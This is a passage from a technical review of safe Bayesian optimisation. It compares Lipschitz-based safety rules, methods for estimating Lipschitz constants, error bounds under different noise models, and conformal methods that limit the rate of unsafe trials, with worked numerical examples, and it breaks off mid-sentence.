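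If E is the exact noise limit, a safe setting with f(x) close to h can return a measurement below h. The user would see an apparent violation and might stop the machine. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent this, because every newly certified setting then satisfies f(x) ≥ h plus the true noise limit. They used the doubled value in their experiments. In the example, doubling E shrinks the radius from 0.3 to 0.27.

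### What LoSBO gives up

LoSBO has no counterpart to SafeOpt's exploration guarantee. That guarantee's proof requires the error band to shrink around f as measurements accumulate, so that the lower confidence value approaches f and the safe set keeps growing. But LoSBO subtracts the full E from each measurement, no matter how often it repeats the trial.

Suppose f(x) = 0.05 at the edge of the safe set, with h = 0 and E = 0.1. SafeOpt could average many measurements and establish that f(x) is at least 0.04. LoSBO can expand the set from x only if a single measurement exceeds 0.1, which requires a noise value above 0.05. If the user has set E cautiously and the real noise never exceeds 0.05, the set stops growing there.

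A bad GP can also stop exploration. LoSBO uses the upper end of the GP's band to find settings where a good result could certify new ones as safe. If the band lies below f at the edge of the safe set, the algorithm may stop testing there too early. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this can happen but did not see it in their experiments. Those experiments used a nearly exact L, and a user who has to enter a larger one will get shorter steps.

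Apart from the seeds, the safe set is a union of balls, one around each tried setting, with radius (yᵢ − E − h)/L. SafeOpt normally needs a grid over all of D, which becomes impractical beyond about three inputs. The same team's LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching each ball separately for the setting with the highest upper confidence value, and the same safety proof applies.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety functions, each with its own L and E. A setting joins the safe set only if it passes the test for every function. The team used the method to tune the controller that steers a self-driving car along a planned path, and each trial was one lap of a test track. In simulation, the method performed about as well as a multi-constraint version of SafeOpt. On the real vehicle, it improved on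 the initial controller without the car leaving the track or breaking another constraint. The team describes this as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type algorithm.

The paper's printed definition of the safe set is wrong, so implementations should use the rule from its proof. The printed definition combines the newest measurement with the distance from any setting in the old safe set. With the numbers used above, a measurement of 1 in the middle of the safe region would then certify settings up to 0.3 beyond its edge, where f may already be close to h. The proof correctly uses the distance from the setting that produced the measurement.

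### Estimating L from data

The steepest chord in a data set is the largest slope between any two noise-free points, where slope is the absolute difference in their values divided by the distance between their settings. This slope never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant L, but it may be smaller because the function may have a narrow, steeper bump between measured settings. Every estimator therefore needs an additional assumption to give an upper bound on L.

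Strongin's approach, from global optimisation in the 1970s, estimates the Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the steepest chord between measurements by a factor r greater than 1. For sin(10πx) on the interval from 0 to 1, 21 evenly spaced settings give a steepest chord of 20, while the true constant is 31.4, so r = 2 is large enough but r = 1.5 is not. With 11 evenly spaced settings, no choice of r helps because all the measurements are zero. In global optimisation, an L that is too small may cause the algorithm to miss the best setting, but in safe exploration it can lead to a crash.

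In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed a statistical method for estimating L. They draw many random pairs of nearby settings, divide the pairs into groups and record the steepest slope in each group. The largest values of a bounded random quantity often follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. They fit this distribution to the recorded slopes and take its upper end as the estimate of L. The estimate can be too high or too low, and it is extrapolated only from the sampled slopes. If the steep part of f occupies a thousandth of the range, 1,000 random pairs have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely.

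Knuth and colleagues applied extreme-value fitting to learned dynamics in 2021. They trained a model of how a robot moves and estimated a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the model and the real robot. Taking L from a simulator leaves this constant unknown. They added a statistical margin to the estimate, so their guarantee for the planned motion is probabilistic and depends on the fitted distribution being appropriate.

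When the measurements are noisy, a steep chord may be due to noise alone. Milanese and Novara (2004) dealt with this in set-membership identification, which keeps every function that is consistent with the assumed limits and the data. A pair of numbers L and E survives the test if at least one function satisfies both, which is the case exactly when

|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 2E for every pair of measurements.

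If measurements at two inputs 0.1 apart return 1.5 and 0.9, a noise bound of E = 0.1 requires the Lipschitz constant L to be at least 4. With E = 0.3, even L = 0 is consistent with the data, because noise could explain the whole difference. The test can rule out a combination of L and E, but a combination that passes may still be wrong.

Calliess and colleagues (2020) use the same subtraction to update an estimate of L during operation. The estimate is the largest value of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E)/d(xᵢ, xⱼ) among the measurements so far. It never exceeds the true L if E is a valid noise bound, but it can become far too large if E is too small. For example, if the noise can reach 0.1 but E is set to 0.05, two measurements taken 0.001 apart can produce an estimate of 100 even if f is constant.

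| Method | What must hold for the estimate to be high enough | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Strongin's multiplier | The true L is at most r times the steepest chord | Too low if the data miss a steep region, otherwise often too high |
| Wood and Zhang's fit | Random samples represent the steepest slopes, and the fitted family is right | Either |
| Knuth and colleagues' margin | The same, for the model's error | Either, with a margin against being too low |
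| Milanese and Novara's test | The user picks an L far enough above the smallest one that survives | The smallest surviving L is too low or exact if E is valid |
| Calliess and colleagues' estimate | The data already contain the steepest slope, undisguised by noise | Too low or exact if E is valid, possibly far too high if E is too small |

The steepest chord gives a proved upper bound on L if the slope of f is assumed to change by at most M per unit of distance. For a function of one input, with noise-free measurements spaced s apart, L is at most the steepest chord's slope plus M·s. With M = 100 and s = 0.01, this determines L to within 1. But the user has to know M, a limit on the second derivative, which is harder to judge than L itself. The method also needs a grid over the whole range, and with six inputs a spacing of 0.01 means about a trillion settings. Fiedler and colleagues cite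 2023 work by Huang and colleagues on the number of samples such estimates require in general.

Lederer and colleagues proposed deriving L from a GP prior, which avoids the grid, but the resulting L is valid only if f is a draw from that prior. Tokmak and colleagues expect that the random functions in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* could also yield estimates of L with guarantees. Such an estimate would depend on the assumption that f resembles those random functions.

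### The samples must already be safe

Fiedler and colleagues reject any estimation of L from trials when no failure is tolerable. Estimating L requires measuring f at many settings. Those trials must also be safe, and the algorithm needs L to verify that they are. It can avoid this circularity by sampling only the seed set, but the slopes there may be a poor guide to the slopes elsewhere.

The boundary of stability is the typical place for a Lipschitz estimate to fail. Suppose a system starts in state 1 and multiplies its state by x at each of 1,000 steps. Let the score be f(x) = 2 − x¹⁰⁰⁰, with safety threshold h = 0, so that a run is safe if the state ends at 2 or below. Two noise-free trials at the stable settings 0.98 and 0.99 both return almost exactly 2, and the slope between them is 0.004. With Strongin's multiplier set to 2, the rule certifies every setting within 230 of the second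 trial, including x = 1.01, where f is about −21,000. The rule would still certify x = 1.01 with a multiplier of 1,000.

A Lipschitz constant that is valid for the whole range is also too large to be useful. The slope of f is about 21 million at x = 1.01, so the algorithm could move only 0.0000001 at a time. Most of that steepness is at unsafe settings, which is the same problem that led Tokmak and colleagues to estimate local norms.

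The Lipschitz rule has a simpler remedy, because L only has to be valid where f is at least h. Suppose f is continuous, D contains the straight line between any two of its settings, and L limits the slope at every safe setting. If the rule certified an unsafe x′ from a tried setting x, f would have to equal h somewhere on the line before x′. Every setting up to the first such point is safe, so f falls by at most L times the distance from x to that point. But the rule certifies x′ only if f could fall at rate L all the way to x′ without dropping below h, so f must still be above h at that earlier point. This is a contradiction, so x′ must be safe.

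In the example, the slope at the edge of the safe region is about 2,000. With L = 2,000, the first step is 0.001, and the algorithm moves from 0.99 to past 1 in about a dozen trials. The user can therefore ignore how badly the machine behaves after it fails, but still has to know how steep f is just before it fails. That slope is about 460,000 times the slope measured between the two trials.

The user can avoid this circularity by estimating the Lipschitz constant from data collected outside the run, for example in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, or on an older machine of the same type. The user then has to assume that the new machine's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of the simulator or older machine.

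### Is L easier to know than B?

Tokmak and colleagues respond to the LoSBO proposal in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, arguing that both L and the noise limit are unknown in advance and that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm. They are right about estimation, because a bump in the function that the samples miss can make both estimates too low.

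Fiedler and colleagues argue that a user can judge a proposed Lipschitz constant L from engineering knowledge, whereas hardly anyone can judge a norm bound B this way. They do not propose estimating L. The braking car example supports their argument, since a limit on the car's slope follows from two familiar quantities. A Lipschitz bound also stays meaningful when the kernel is wrong, while a small error in the length scale can make the norm infinite. The example of the controller near its stability boundary supports Tokmak and colleagues, because an engineer who has seen only the flat part of the score has little basis for choosing L = 2,000 over L = 20.

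For some scores, no L is valid. Stenger and colleagues report that users often give every crashed trial a fixed penalty. If a robot scores 0.5 just before it starts to fall and −10 once it falls, f jumps at the boundary and has no Lipschitz constant. Limiting L to the safe side doesn't help, because the argument for doing so requires f to be continuous. The user can often avoid the jump by choosing a different safety function, such as the robot's largest tilt angle during the trial. This angle may rise gradually as trials come closer to a fall, which gives the user some warning.

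## Noise: bounded, sub-Gaussian, heavy-tailed and adversarial

Safety arguments based on B or L both start from measurements, which limit f only if their errors are limited. SafeOpt's certificate assumes conditionally sub-Gaussian noise with constant R, and LoSBO assumes that no error exceeds E. Neither assumption always holds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* gives network delays and radar readings as examples of heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are far more common than under a Gaussian. A miscalibrated sensor has a constant error that averaging does not remove, and a sensor that fails can return any number.

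### What each class of noise costs

Teutsch and colleagues work with four classes of noise, each of which contains the one before it:

- Bounded noise never exceeds E in size.
- Sub-Gaussian noise with constant R is the standard case, in which a limit on E[exp(νε)] holds for every ν. Thermal noise in a resistor is an example.
- Sub-exponential noise has to satisfy the same limit only for |ν| < 1/a, where a is a second number that the user supplies. Its tails can be much heavier, as in some models of the errors in wind-power forecasts.
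- Finite-variance noise has a standard deviation of at most s, with no other limit on its tails. Log-normal distributions, which economists use for company sizes, belong here.

Allowing a wider class of noise increases the noise part of the error band, which has to limit the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ(x)εᵢ. The table gives this part for δ = 0.01, a grid of 100 settings and one fixed time. Here max|wᵢ| is the largest single weight, and s is again a limit on the standard deviation. A small allowance for the gaps in the grid must be added to these values.

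| Noise class | Noise part of the band at x |
|---|---|
| Bounded | The smaller of 4.6·E·‖w(x)‖ and 4.6·s·‖w(x)‖ + 7.1·E·max\|wᵢ(x)\| |
| Sub-Gaussian | 4.6·R·‖w(x)‖ |
| Sub-exponential | The larger of 4.6·R·‖w(x)‖ and 21.2·a·max\|wᵢ(x)\| |
| Finite variance | 141·s·‖w(x)‖ |

Sub-exponential noise gives a wider band than sub-Gaussian noise only while single measurements dominate the estimate. If the algorithm repeats one setting n times, each weight is about 1/n and ‖w(x)‖ is about 1/√n. With a = R, the term with 21.2 is larger for up to 21 repeats. With more repeats, the band is as narrow as for sub-Gaussian noise.

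When the user knows only the noise variance, the multiplier is 141, which is 30 times the sub-Gaussian multiplier of 4.6. The gap widens as the grid grows. With a hundred times more settings, 10,000 in total, the sub-Gaussian multiplier rises to 5.5 and the variance-only multiplier rises to 1,414. The chance that sub-Gaussian noise exceeds c standard units falls like exp(−c²/2), so a slightly larger c is enough to cover the extra settings. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality bounds that chance by 1/c², so c must be ten times larger.

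A better proof could not reduce the multiplier of 141 by much. Suppose the noise is zero except with probability 1 in 10,000, when it is 100s or −100s, so that its standard deviation is exactly s. If the algorithm measures 100 well-separated settings once each, the chance of at least one such error is about 1 per cent, which is the entire failure probability allowed by δ. Any method that keeps the usual estimate μ(x) therefore needs a multiplier of about 100.

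That estimate is sensitive to outliers because it is linear in the measurements. An error of size e in measurement i shifts μ(x) by wᵢ(x)·e, however implausible the measurement looks. With λ = 0.01, an isolated measurement has a weight of 0.99 at its own setting, so an error of 10 raises the estimate there by 9.9. The band does not widen in response, because σ(x) does not depend on the measured values. An upward outlier can therefore lead the algorithm to certify a setting that crashes the machine.

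### Tests with skewed noise

Teutsch and colleagues compared their bounds on chi-squared noise, the square of a Gaussian variable, shifted to average zero. Its largest errors are all positive, and it is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. The variance-only band widened as data accumulated. To hold for all trials at once, the bound divides δ among them in shares proportional to 1/t², and Chebyshev's inequality then makes the multiplier grow in proportion to t. In the example above, the multiplier would reach about 9,000 at the fiftieth trial, compared with 6.2 for sub-Gaussian noise. SafeOpt intersects each band with all earlier ones, so its band would stop narrowing, but it would not widen. A user who fixes the number of trials in advance can divide δ equally, which keeps the multiplier constant.

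They then used the bounds in a simulated controller for a system whose dynamics were partly unknown. At each of 1,000 test states, the controller looked for an input that would provably keep the next state above a limit. With the sub-exponential bound, it found one at 71.6 per cent of the states by the end of the run. With the variance-only bound, it never found one. These percentages measure how often the controller could act, not how often it was safe. The variance-only bound is valid, but a controller that can never find a provably safe input is useless.

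The test favours a user who knows the noise class, because someone who enters sub-exponential constants for heavier-tailed noise would get the same narrow band without the guarantee. These bounds also lack a proof for settings chosen based on noisy results.

### Cutting off large measurements

One response to heavy tails is to change the estimate, as Chowdhury and Gopalan did in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019). Their algorithm sets to zero every measurement whose absolute value exceeds a threshold bₜ, then computes the posterior mean from the altered data. This limits how far an outlier can shift the estimate but introduces a bias, so the algorithm also multiplies the width of the band by bₜ.

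To set bₜ, the user needs an upper bound v on a moment of the measurements, such as the average of y². If the noise has mean zero, the average of y² at x is f(x)² plus the noise variance. Teutsch and colleagues object that choosing v therefore requires knowledge of f as well as of the noise. A user who has assumed a norm bound B already has the necessary limit on |f(x)|, since |f(x)| ≤ B·√k(x, x).

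The more serious problem is the width, because the cut-off depends on the size of f, not the size of the noise. With B = 10 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, v is about 100. In the improved version by Teutsch and colleagues, the cut-off is √v · t^(1/4), which is about 21 at the twentieth trial, and the noise part of the band at an isolated measurement is about 220. The variance-only bound gives 14, and the norm bound alone confines f to between −10 and 10.

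In the chi-squared test, the sub-exponential band covered less than a hundredth of the area of Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2019 band and less than a tenth of the area of the improved version. The controller never found a provably safe input with the 2019 band, and with the improved version it found none after the first 50 measurements. Chowdhury and Gopalan designed their method to maximise reward, with no safety constraint. Their band is valid, so SafeOpt could use it, but SafeOpt would rarely certify any input as safe.

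### Taking medians of repeated trials

A median-of-means estimate is less sensitive to outliers than a plain average. It splits repeated measurements into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. A few large errors distort only the averages of their own groups, so the median changes little. Teutsch and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative for heavy-tailed noise but do not analyse it.

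Suppose a safe-exploration algorithm runs 61 trials at each setting it chooses and treats each result as its own group, the simplest case. By Chebyshev's inequality, each result is off by 2s or more with probability at most 1/4. The median is off by that much only if at least 31 of the 61 results are, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to about 1 in 2,000. Over 20 chosen settings, all the medians are therefore within 2s of the truth with probability above 99 per cent. If the algorithm averaged the 61 results instead, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee only that all the averages are within 5.7s of the truth at the same confidence.

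The repeats are fresh trials at a setting that the algorithm has already certified, so this argument holds even though the algorithm chose the setting from earlier results. The repeats raise the number of flights from 20 to 1,220. If the noise is skewed, the median may be biased, so the sub-Gaussian theory does not apply to it. But its error is bounded, so it can still be used with a rule that needs only an error bound, such as LoSBO's.

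### Sampling the noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* asks for a different kind of knowledge. The user must be able to draw samples from the noise distribution, whatever its shape, and must know the RKHS norm of f. Before each trial, the algorithm draws a batch of noise samples and takes the largest absolute value as its limit for that trial's error. With the published settings and a single function, the batch has 71 samples at the first trial and 171 at the two-hundredth. The confidence multiplier becomes at most

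β = ‖f‖ₖ + √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²)/√λ,

where ε̄ᵢ is the limit for trial i. In the earlier example of 20 separate settings, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, this gives a β of about 22, close to the 20.1 of the standard formula.

The method can also handle noise that varies between settings, provided the user can sample the noise at each setting. A user who relies on R instead has to choose a value that covers the noisiest setting in D. The team tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a safety violation, but it supplied the noise model itself and left learning one from data to future work.

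The stated guarantee is safety with probability at least 0.9, at confidence 0.999. The proof supports this for a single trial but not for a whole run, as with the norm estimates in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. If each of 20 independent noise limits holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all 20 hold is only about 0.12. The practical risk is probably much smaller, because the largest of 71 samples is usually well above a typical error, and β depends only on the sum of the squared errors.

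### Worst-case bounds for bounded noise

If the user can assert that no error exceeds E, probability can drop out of the argument altogether. The true f then belongs to the set of functions g that satisfy

|yᵢ − g(xᵢ)| ≤ E for every measurement, and ‖g‖ₖ ≤ B.

The lowest value that any such g takes at x is a lower bound on f(x). This bound is exact in the sense that nobody can improve on it without further information, because the function that attains it could be the true one.

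The worst function is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at the measured settings and at x, since any other component would add to the norm without changing the values at those points. A computer therefore only has to find the weights, not search through infinitely many functions. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Scharnhorst and colleagues published this exact bound in 2023. The user has to solve a separate problem for each x, and the number of unknowns grows with the number of measurements.

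Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, found a version that uses the ordinary GP formulas. They limit the sum of the squared errors to W² instead of limiting each error. For any λ > 0,

(f(x) − μ(x))² ≤ σ²(x) · (B² + W²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y).

The bracket limits how far f can be from μ. The squared norm of f plus 1/λ times the sum of the squared errors is at most B² + W²/λ. Any function and errors that fit the data make this sum at least yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, so f can differ from μ only as far as the gap between these two bounds allows. Every λ gives a valid band, and the best λ for each x gives the exact one.

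Suppose a single trial returns 1.5, with E = W = 0.1, B = 10 and k(x, x) = 1. The lower end of the band at the measured setting is 0.50 when λ = 0.01 and 1.36 when λ = 0.0001. As λ shrinks towards zero, the lower end approaches 1.4, which is the measurement minus the largest possible error.

These bounds are much tighter than the sub-Gaussian bounds when data are scarce. After 20 trials at well-separated settings with R = 0.1, the standard band had a half-width of 2.0 at a measured setting. If each error is at most E = 0.1, the exact bound has a half-width of at most 0.1 there. If only the sum of squared errors is limited, with W² = 20E², the half-width can reach 0.45, because all of the permitted error could be in one measurement.

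Maddalena and colleagues (2021) and Reed and colleagues (2025) gave closed-form bounds, which are faster to compute but wider. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* that these bounds add the worst-case error from the unseen function to the worst-case error from noise. There may be no single function and noise sequence that produces both errors.

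The 2026 paper also extends the exact bound to functions with several outputs and to errors with a known joint limit. Its example is a simulated quadrotor in wind that can be eight times stronger horizontally than vertically. On a scale where 0 is the width of the exact band and 1 is the width of the band without any data, the band averaged 0.22 with 100 measurements when a single number E replaced the joint limit, and 0.70 with the formula by Reed and colleagues. In the worst cases, that formula gave a wider band than using no data. With 1,000 measurements, the exact solution took about five minutes on average, and the closed formula took a twentieth of a second. An approximate search for the best noise parameters took five seconds, and the user can stop it at any time and still have a valid band.

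### Bias, correlation and the price of certainty

The worst-case argument assumes nothing about the errors except that they all stay within E. They need not be independent or average zero, so the argument covers a miscalibrated sensor, a gust that affects ten trials in a row and an adversary who chooses every error. It also holds however the algorithm picked its settings. Like LoSBO's certificate, SafeOpt's needs no δ when it uses such a band.

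The sub-Gaussian theory can fail badly in the same situations. Suppose a sensor always reads 0.08 too high and adds random errors of at most 0.02. A user who sees small fluctuations may think R = 0.1 is generous. After 1,000 repeats at one setting, the standard band with B = 10, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 has a half-width of 0.05. Its center is 0.08 too high, so the band misses the true value in practically every run. The worst-case bound with E = 0.1 still holds because no error exceeds 0.1. Teutsch and colleagues extend their sub-Gaussian bound to correlated errors, but the user must supply a limit on the correlations, and the errors must still average zero.

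A worst-case band, however, improves less than a probabilistic one as data accumulate. Lahr and colleagues compared their 2025 worst-case bound with the standard probabilistic bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, using up to 1,000 measurements with independent, bounded noise. Their band was much narrower at first but then stopped improving, while the probabilistic band kept shrinking and eventually became narrower. If the noise is not independent, similar measurements may all share the same error, so taking more of them may add no information.

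Worst-case bounds can also be used to check the assumptions, much as Milanese and Novara's test checks L and E. If the bracket in the formula is negative for any λ, no function with norm at most B can explain the data with errors within the noise limit, so at least one of the kernel, B and the noise limit must be wrong. Passing the check does not prove the assumptions.

### Corrupted measurements

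In research on adversarial corruption, an opponent chooses an error cₜ that is added to the ordinary noise. Ezzerg and colleagues describe two ways of limiting the opponent. In one, used by Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), the sizes |cₜ| sum to at most a known budget C. The resulting guarantee is a bound on regret that grows with C.

A budget C on the total size of corruptions could also protect safety. Since λ‖w(x)‖² ≤ σ²(x), no single weight exceeds σ(x)/√λ, so the corruptions shift the estimate by at most Cσ(x)/√λ. Adding C/√λ to β therefore makes the error band valid again. With λ = 0.01 and C = 1, β rises by 10 and the half-width at a measured setting rises by about 1. But a single sensor reading that is off by 50 requires C ≥ 50, which raises β by at least 500 and ends exploration.

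Ezzerg and colleagues therefore limit the number of corruptions but let each be arbitrarily large. Their method treats a measurement normally if it lies within a chosen distance of its expected value. Beyond that distance, the method assigns the measurement a noise variance that grows with the distance, which reduces its influence. They prove that average regret over T trials still tends to zero if the number of corruptions grows more slowly than T^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 trials. A second version, which adapts the expected value to the data, has a weaker guarantee, with a limit of T^(1/7), but did better in their tests.

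These theorems do not guarantee safety. The paper derives an error band, but it is very wide when measurements are precise. With k(x, x) = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, allowing for one corruption multiplies its width by at least 100. With a noise variance of 1, the factor is 1.7. Computing the band also requires knowing the number of corruptions in advance, whereas in the experiments the algorithm estimated it by counting suspicious measurements.

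Ignoring outliers can be dangerous. In one experiment, researchers tuned the training of an image classifier while an adversary crashed some runs. The algorithm did well because it ignored the crashes, which was correct because they were unrelated to the settings. But when a quadrotor crashes at a new pair of gains, the terrible score is probably the most informative measurement of the run.

A simple rule can protect safety against a limited number of arbitrary errors. Suppose at most c results in the whole run are corrupt and all others are within E of the true value f(x). The algorithm measures each chosen setting at least c + 1 times and uses the (c + 1)th highest result. At least one of the c + 1 highest results is uncorrupted, and the result used is no higher than that one, so it exceeds f(x) by at most E. LoSBO can then apply its usual rule. When c = 1, this means flying each setting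 twice and using the lower score.

### Where R and E come from

Lahr and colleagues (2026) note that a user can set noise limits from domain knowledge or estimate them from data. Sometimes the measurement scale determines a limit. If a score always lies between 0 and 1 and f(x) is its average, the noise is sub-Gaussian with R = 0.5, whatever its distribution. This value is certain to be valid but often far too large to permit exploration. The guarantee still holds if R, E or s is overstated, because this only widens the band.

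The standard deviation of results from repeated trials at the safe seed is only a lower limit on R, so using it as an estimate of R can give a value that is too small. Suppose the noise is 0 in 99 per cent of trials and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 0.1, but the smallest valid R is about 0.31.

The sample may also contain no outliers. If 1,000 repeats produce no error above 0.1, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of larger errors is still about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a run of 50 trials would have a 14 per cent chance of including at least one. Noise may also be lower at the seed than elsewhere, because a cautious controller that barely moves the vehicle gives repeatable scores, while aggressive gains near the edge of stability amplify gusts.

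If R is too small, the certificate is void, but the band may still hold because the proved β is so large. In the example of 20 trials, a user who enters R = 0.1 for the noise with rare errors of ±1 understates R by a factor of three, but the half-width of 2.0 still covers such an error.

Grossly understating R removes that cushion. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* reports that a standard safe algorithm tried unsafe settings under heavy-tailed noise while the new method stayed safe. The noise followed a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled by a fifth of the setting's absolute value. But the standard algorithm used R = 0.00001, and at a setting of 0.5 the noise scale was 10,000 times that. Its β therefore included almost no allowance for noise, and Gaussian noise of the same size could have caused the same violations.

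## Guarantees that do without a norm bound

SafeOpt guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every trial in a run is safe. Two recent methods drop the norm bound B but give weaker guarantees. Online conformal optimisation limits the share of unsafe trials in a run, and function-based uncertainty limits each trial's probability of being unsafe.

### Widening the band after a violation

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) adjust the confidence multiplier β during the run, raising it after an unsafe trial and lowering it after a safe one. They adapted the idea from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, in which Gibbs and Candès (2021) tune prediction intervals according to how often earlier intervals missed. Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run frequency of misses approaches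 the chosen level whatever process generates the data.

The user fixes the number of trials T, the permitted share of unsafe trials α and a step size η. If measurements have no noise, the algorithm knows after each trial whether f(xₜ) was below the threshold h. It sets errₜ = 1 if so and errₜ = 0 otherwise, and updates a running excess cₜ:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(errₜ − α₀), with α₀ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η)/(T − 1).

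The user picks any starting value c₁ below 1. The multiplier for trial t is

βₜ = Φ⁻¹((1 + cₜ)/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and the algorithm first moves any cₜ outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. An excess of 0.95 gives β = 1.96 and an excess of 0 gives β = 0. At 1 or above, β is infinite, so the band certifies nothing and the algorithm has to repeat a seed.

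To see why this limits violations, suppose trial τ is the last unsafe one and n violations came before it. Then cτ was below 1, since otherwise the algorithm would have tried a safe seed. Adding up the updates gives cτ = c₁ + η(n − α₀(τ − 1)), so n is less than (1 − c₁)/η + α₀(T − 1). By the definition of α₀, the total number of violations, n + 1, is therefore less than Tα with certainty, for any f.

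The argument holds only if α₀ is at least zero, which means Tα ≥ 1 + (1 − c₁)/η. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above zero, but it fails when α is below 1/T, because a single violation then exceeds the limit and nothing in the rule prevents the first one.

### A straight line on which the first trial fails

Zhang and colleagues call their safety guarantee "assumption-free". The theorem holds for any shape of f, but it does not protect the first trials, even when f is simple.

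Suppose there is one gain x between 0 and 1, with f(x) = 1.5 − 3x, h = 0 and a seed at x = 0, so every gain above 0.5 is unsafe. The kernel is squared exponential with ℓ = 0.2. The other settings are T = 50, α = 0.3 and η = 2, as in the paper's first experiment, and c₁ = 0. Then α₀ is 0.276, so an unsafe trial raises the excess by 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by 0.55.

The algorithm has measured 1.5 at the seed. The GP's estimate shrinks towards zero away from the seed but stays positive, and with β₁ = 0 the lower confidence value equals the estimate. The algorithm therefore certifies the whole range and tries x = 1, the gain with the most uncertain estimate.

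| Trial | Excess cₜ | βₜ | Gain tried | True value f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 1.45 | Infinite | 0 (the seed) | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.27 |

Two of the first five trials are unsafe, which is consistent with the theorem because it allows up to 15 violations in 50 trials. After the first measurement, the Lipschitz rule with L = 3 would have certified exactly the gains up to 0.5. Starting from c₁ = 0.99 raises β₁ to 2.6, but any finite β₁ certifies some neighbours of the seed, and a different f could fall below h at those points.

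Gibbs and Candès say their error bound is approximately tight for the worst case just after the start. With their step size of 0.005 and a target of 10 per cent, the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues can handle much shorter runs because they use a larger step size and can fall back on a safe seed.

### Where a violation rate is enough

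A limit on the violation rate makes sense if the user can tolerate each failure. A clinic adjusting a stimulation device might accept brief discomfort in a few of 50 settings, as long as it eventually finds a better one. The limit doesn't help if a robot breaks on its first trial, because the algorithm would have become more cautious only on the second. The rate also doesn't reflect severity, so a result just below the threshold counts the same as a disastrous one.

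Controlling the violation rate is not always appropriate in medical applications. When each trial involves a different patient, caution with later patients does not undo harm to an earlier one. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the method to trials that compare a new treatment with standard care. Their example allows a blood-pressure drug to do worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance in 1 per cent of trials, but they warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones. Fiedler and colleagues likewise list harm to patients, along with the destruction of a robot, as something to avoid altogether with very high probability.

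Avery and colleagues also state a stronger theorem than their proof supports. They claim that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but the result they cite from Zhang and colleagues limits only the share of violations over the run. In the straight-line example, the first trial is certain to be unsafe, although the run as a whole stays within its limit.

### Noisy safety results

With noise, a measurement above h may come from an unsafe setting. The second version of the algorithm therefore counts a violation whenever yₜ is below h + ω. The noise must be independent, with a known bound on its upper tail, and the user picks ω so that each noise value reaches ω with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). For T = 25 and δ = 0.1, this probability is 0.42 per cent, so ω is about 2.6 standard deviations if the noise is Gaussian. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then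 counts every unsafe trial, and at most a fraction α of the trials are unsafe.

In the published proof, the claim that the counted violations never exceed αT is wrong. Noise can push even a seed's result below h + ω, so the count can keep rising while the algorithm repeats a seed. The theorem still holds, because the argument about the last unsafe trial works as long as the count is never too low. If f at a seed is close to h, though, these false alarms can keep the algorithm there.

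Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise tail from samples. In the example with T = 25, their formula requires about 130,000 noise samples to keep the added failure probability at 1 per cent.

### How the conformal method performed

In the main simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave the GP a length scale three times too long. The constraint function was a sum of squared exponential bumps, so its norm under the wrong kernel was infinite and no finite B was valid for SafeOpt. With T = 50 and α = 0.3, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 0.3 for much of the run, while the new method's rate stayed below 0.3 throughout. The new method reached 97.5 per cent of the best safe performance by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 per cent by trial 25.

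With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound B, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83 per cent in 20 trials. The conformal method, with α = 0.1, reached 84.5 per cent, so allowing some violations gained little when SafeOpt's assumptions held.

Two more tests covered film recommendations, where a rating below 4 counted as a violation, and a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements. SafeOpt used a guessed B = 3 in both. It recommended films that users rated below 4, and it met the reactor's safety target only when the noise was large enough to widen its band. The conformal method met its targets in both tests.

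### Sampling whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, replace the norm bound with a procedure that generates complete candidate functions. The user writes f on a finite grid as

f(x) = Σⱼ bⱼ φⱼ(x),

chooses the building blocks φⱼ, and supplies a distribution for the coefficients bⱼ. The blocks can be waves, kernel bumps or steps. Before each new trial, the algorithm does the following:

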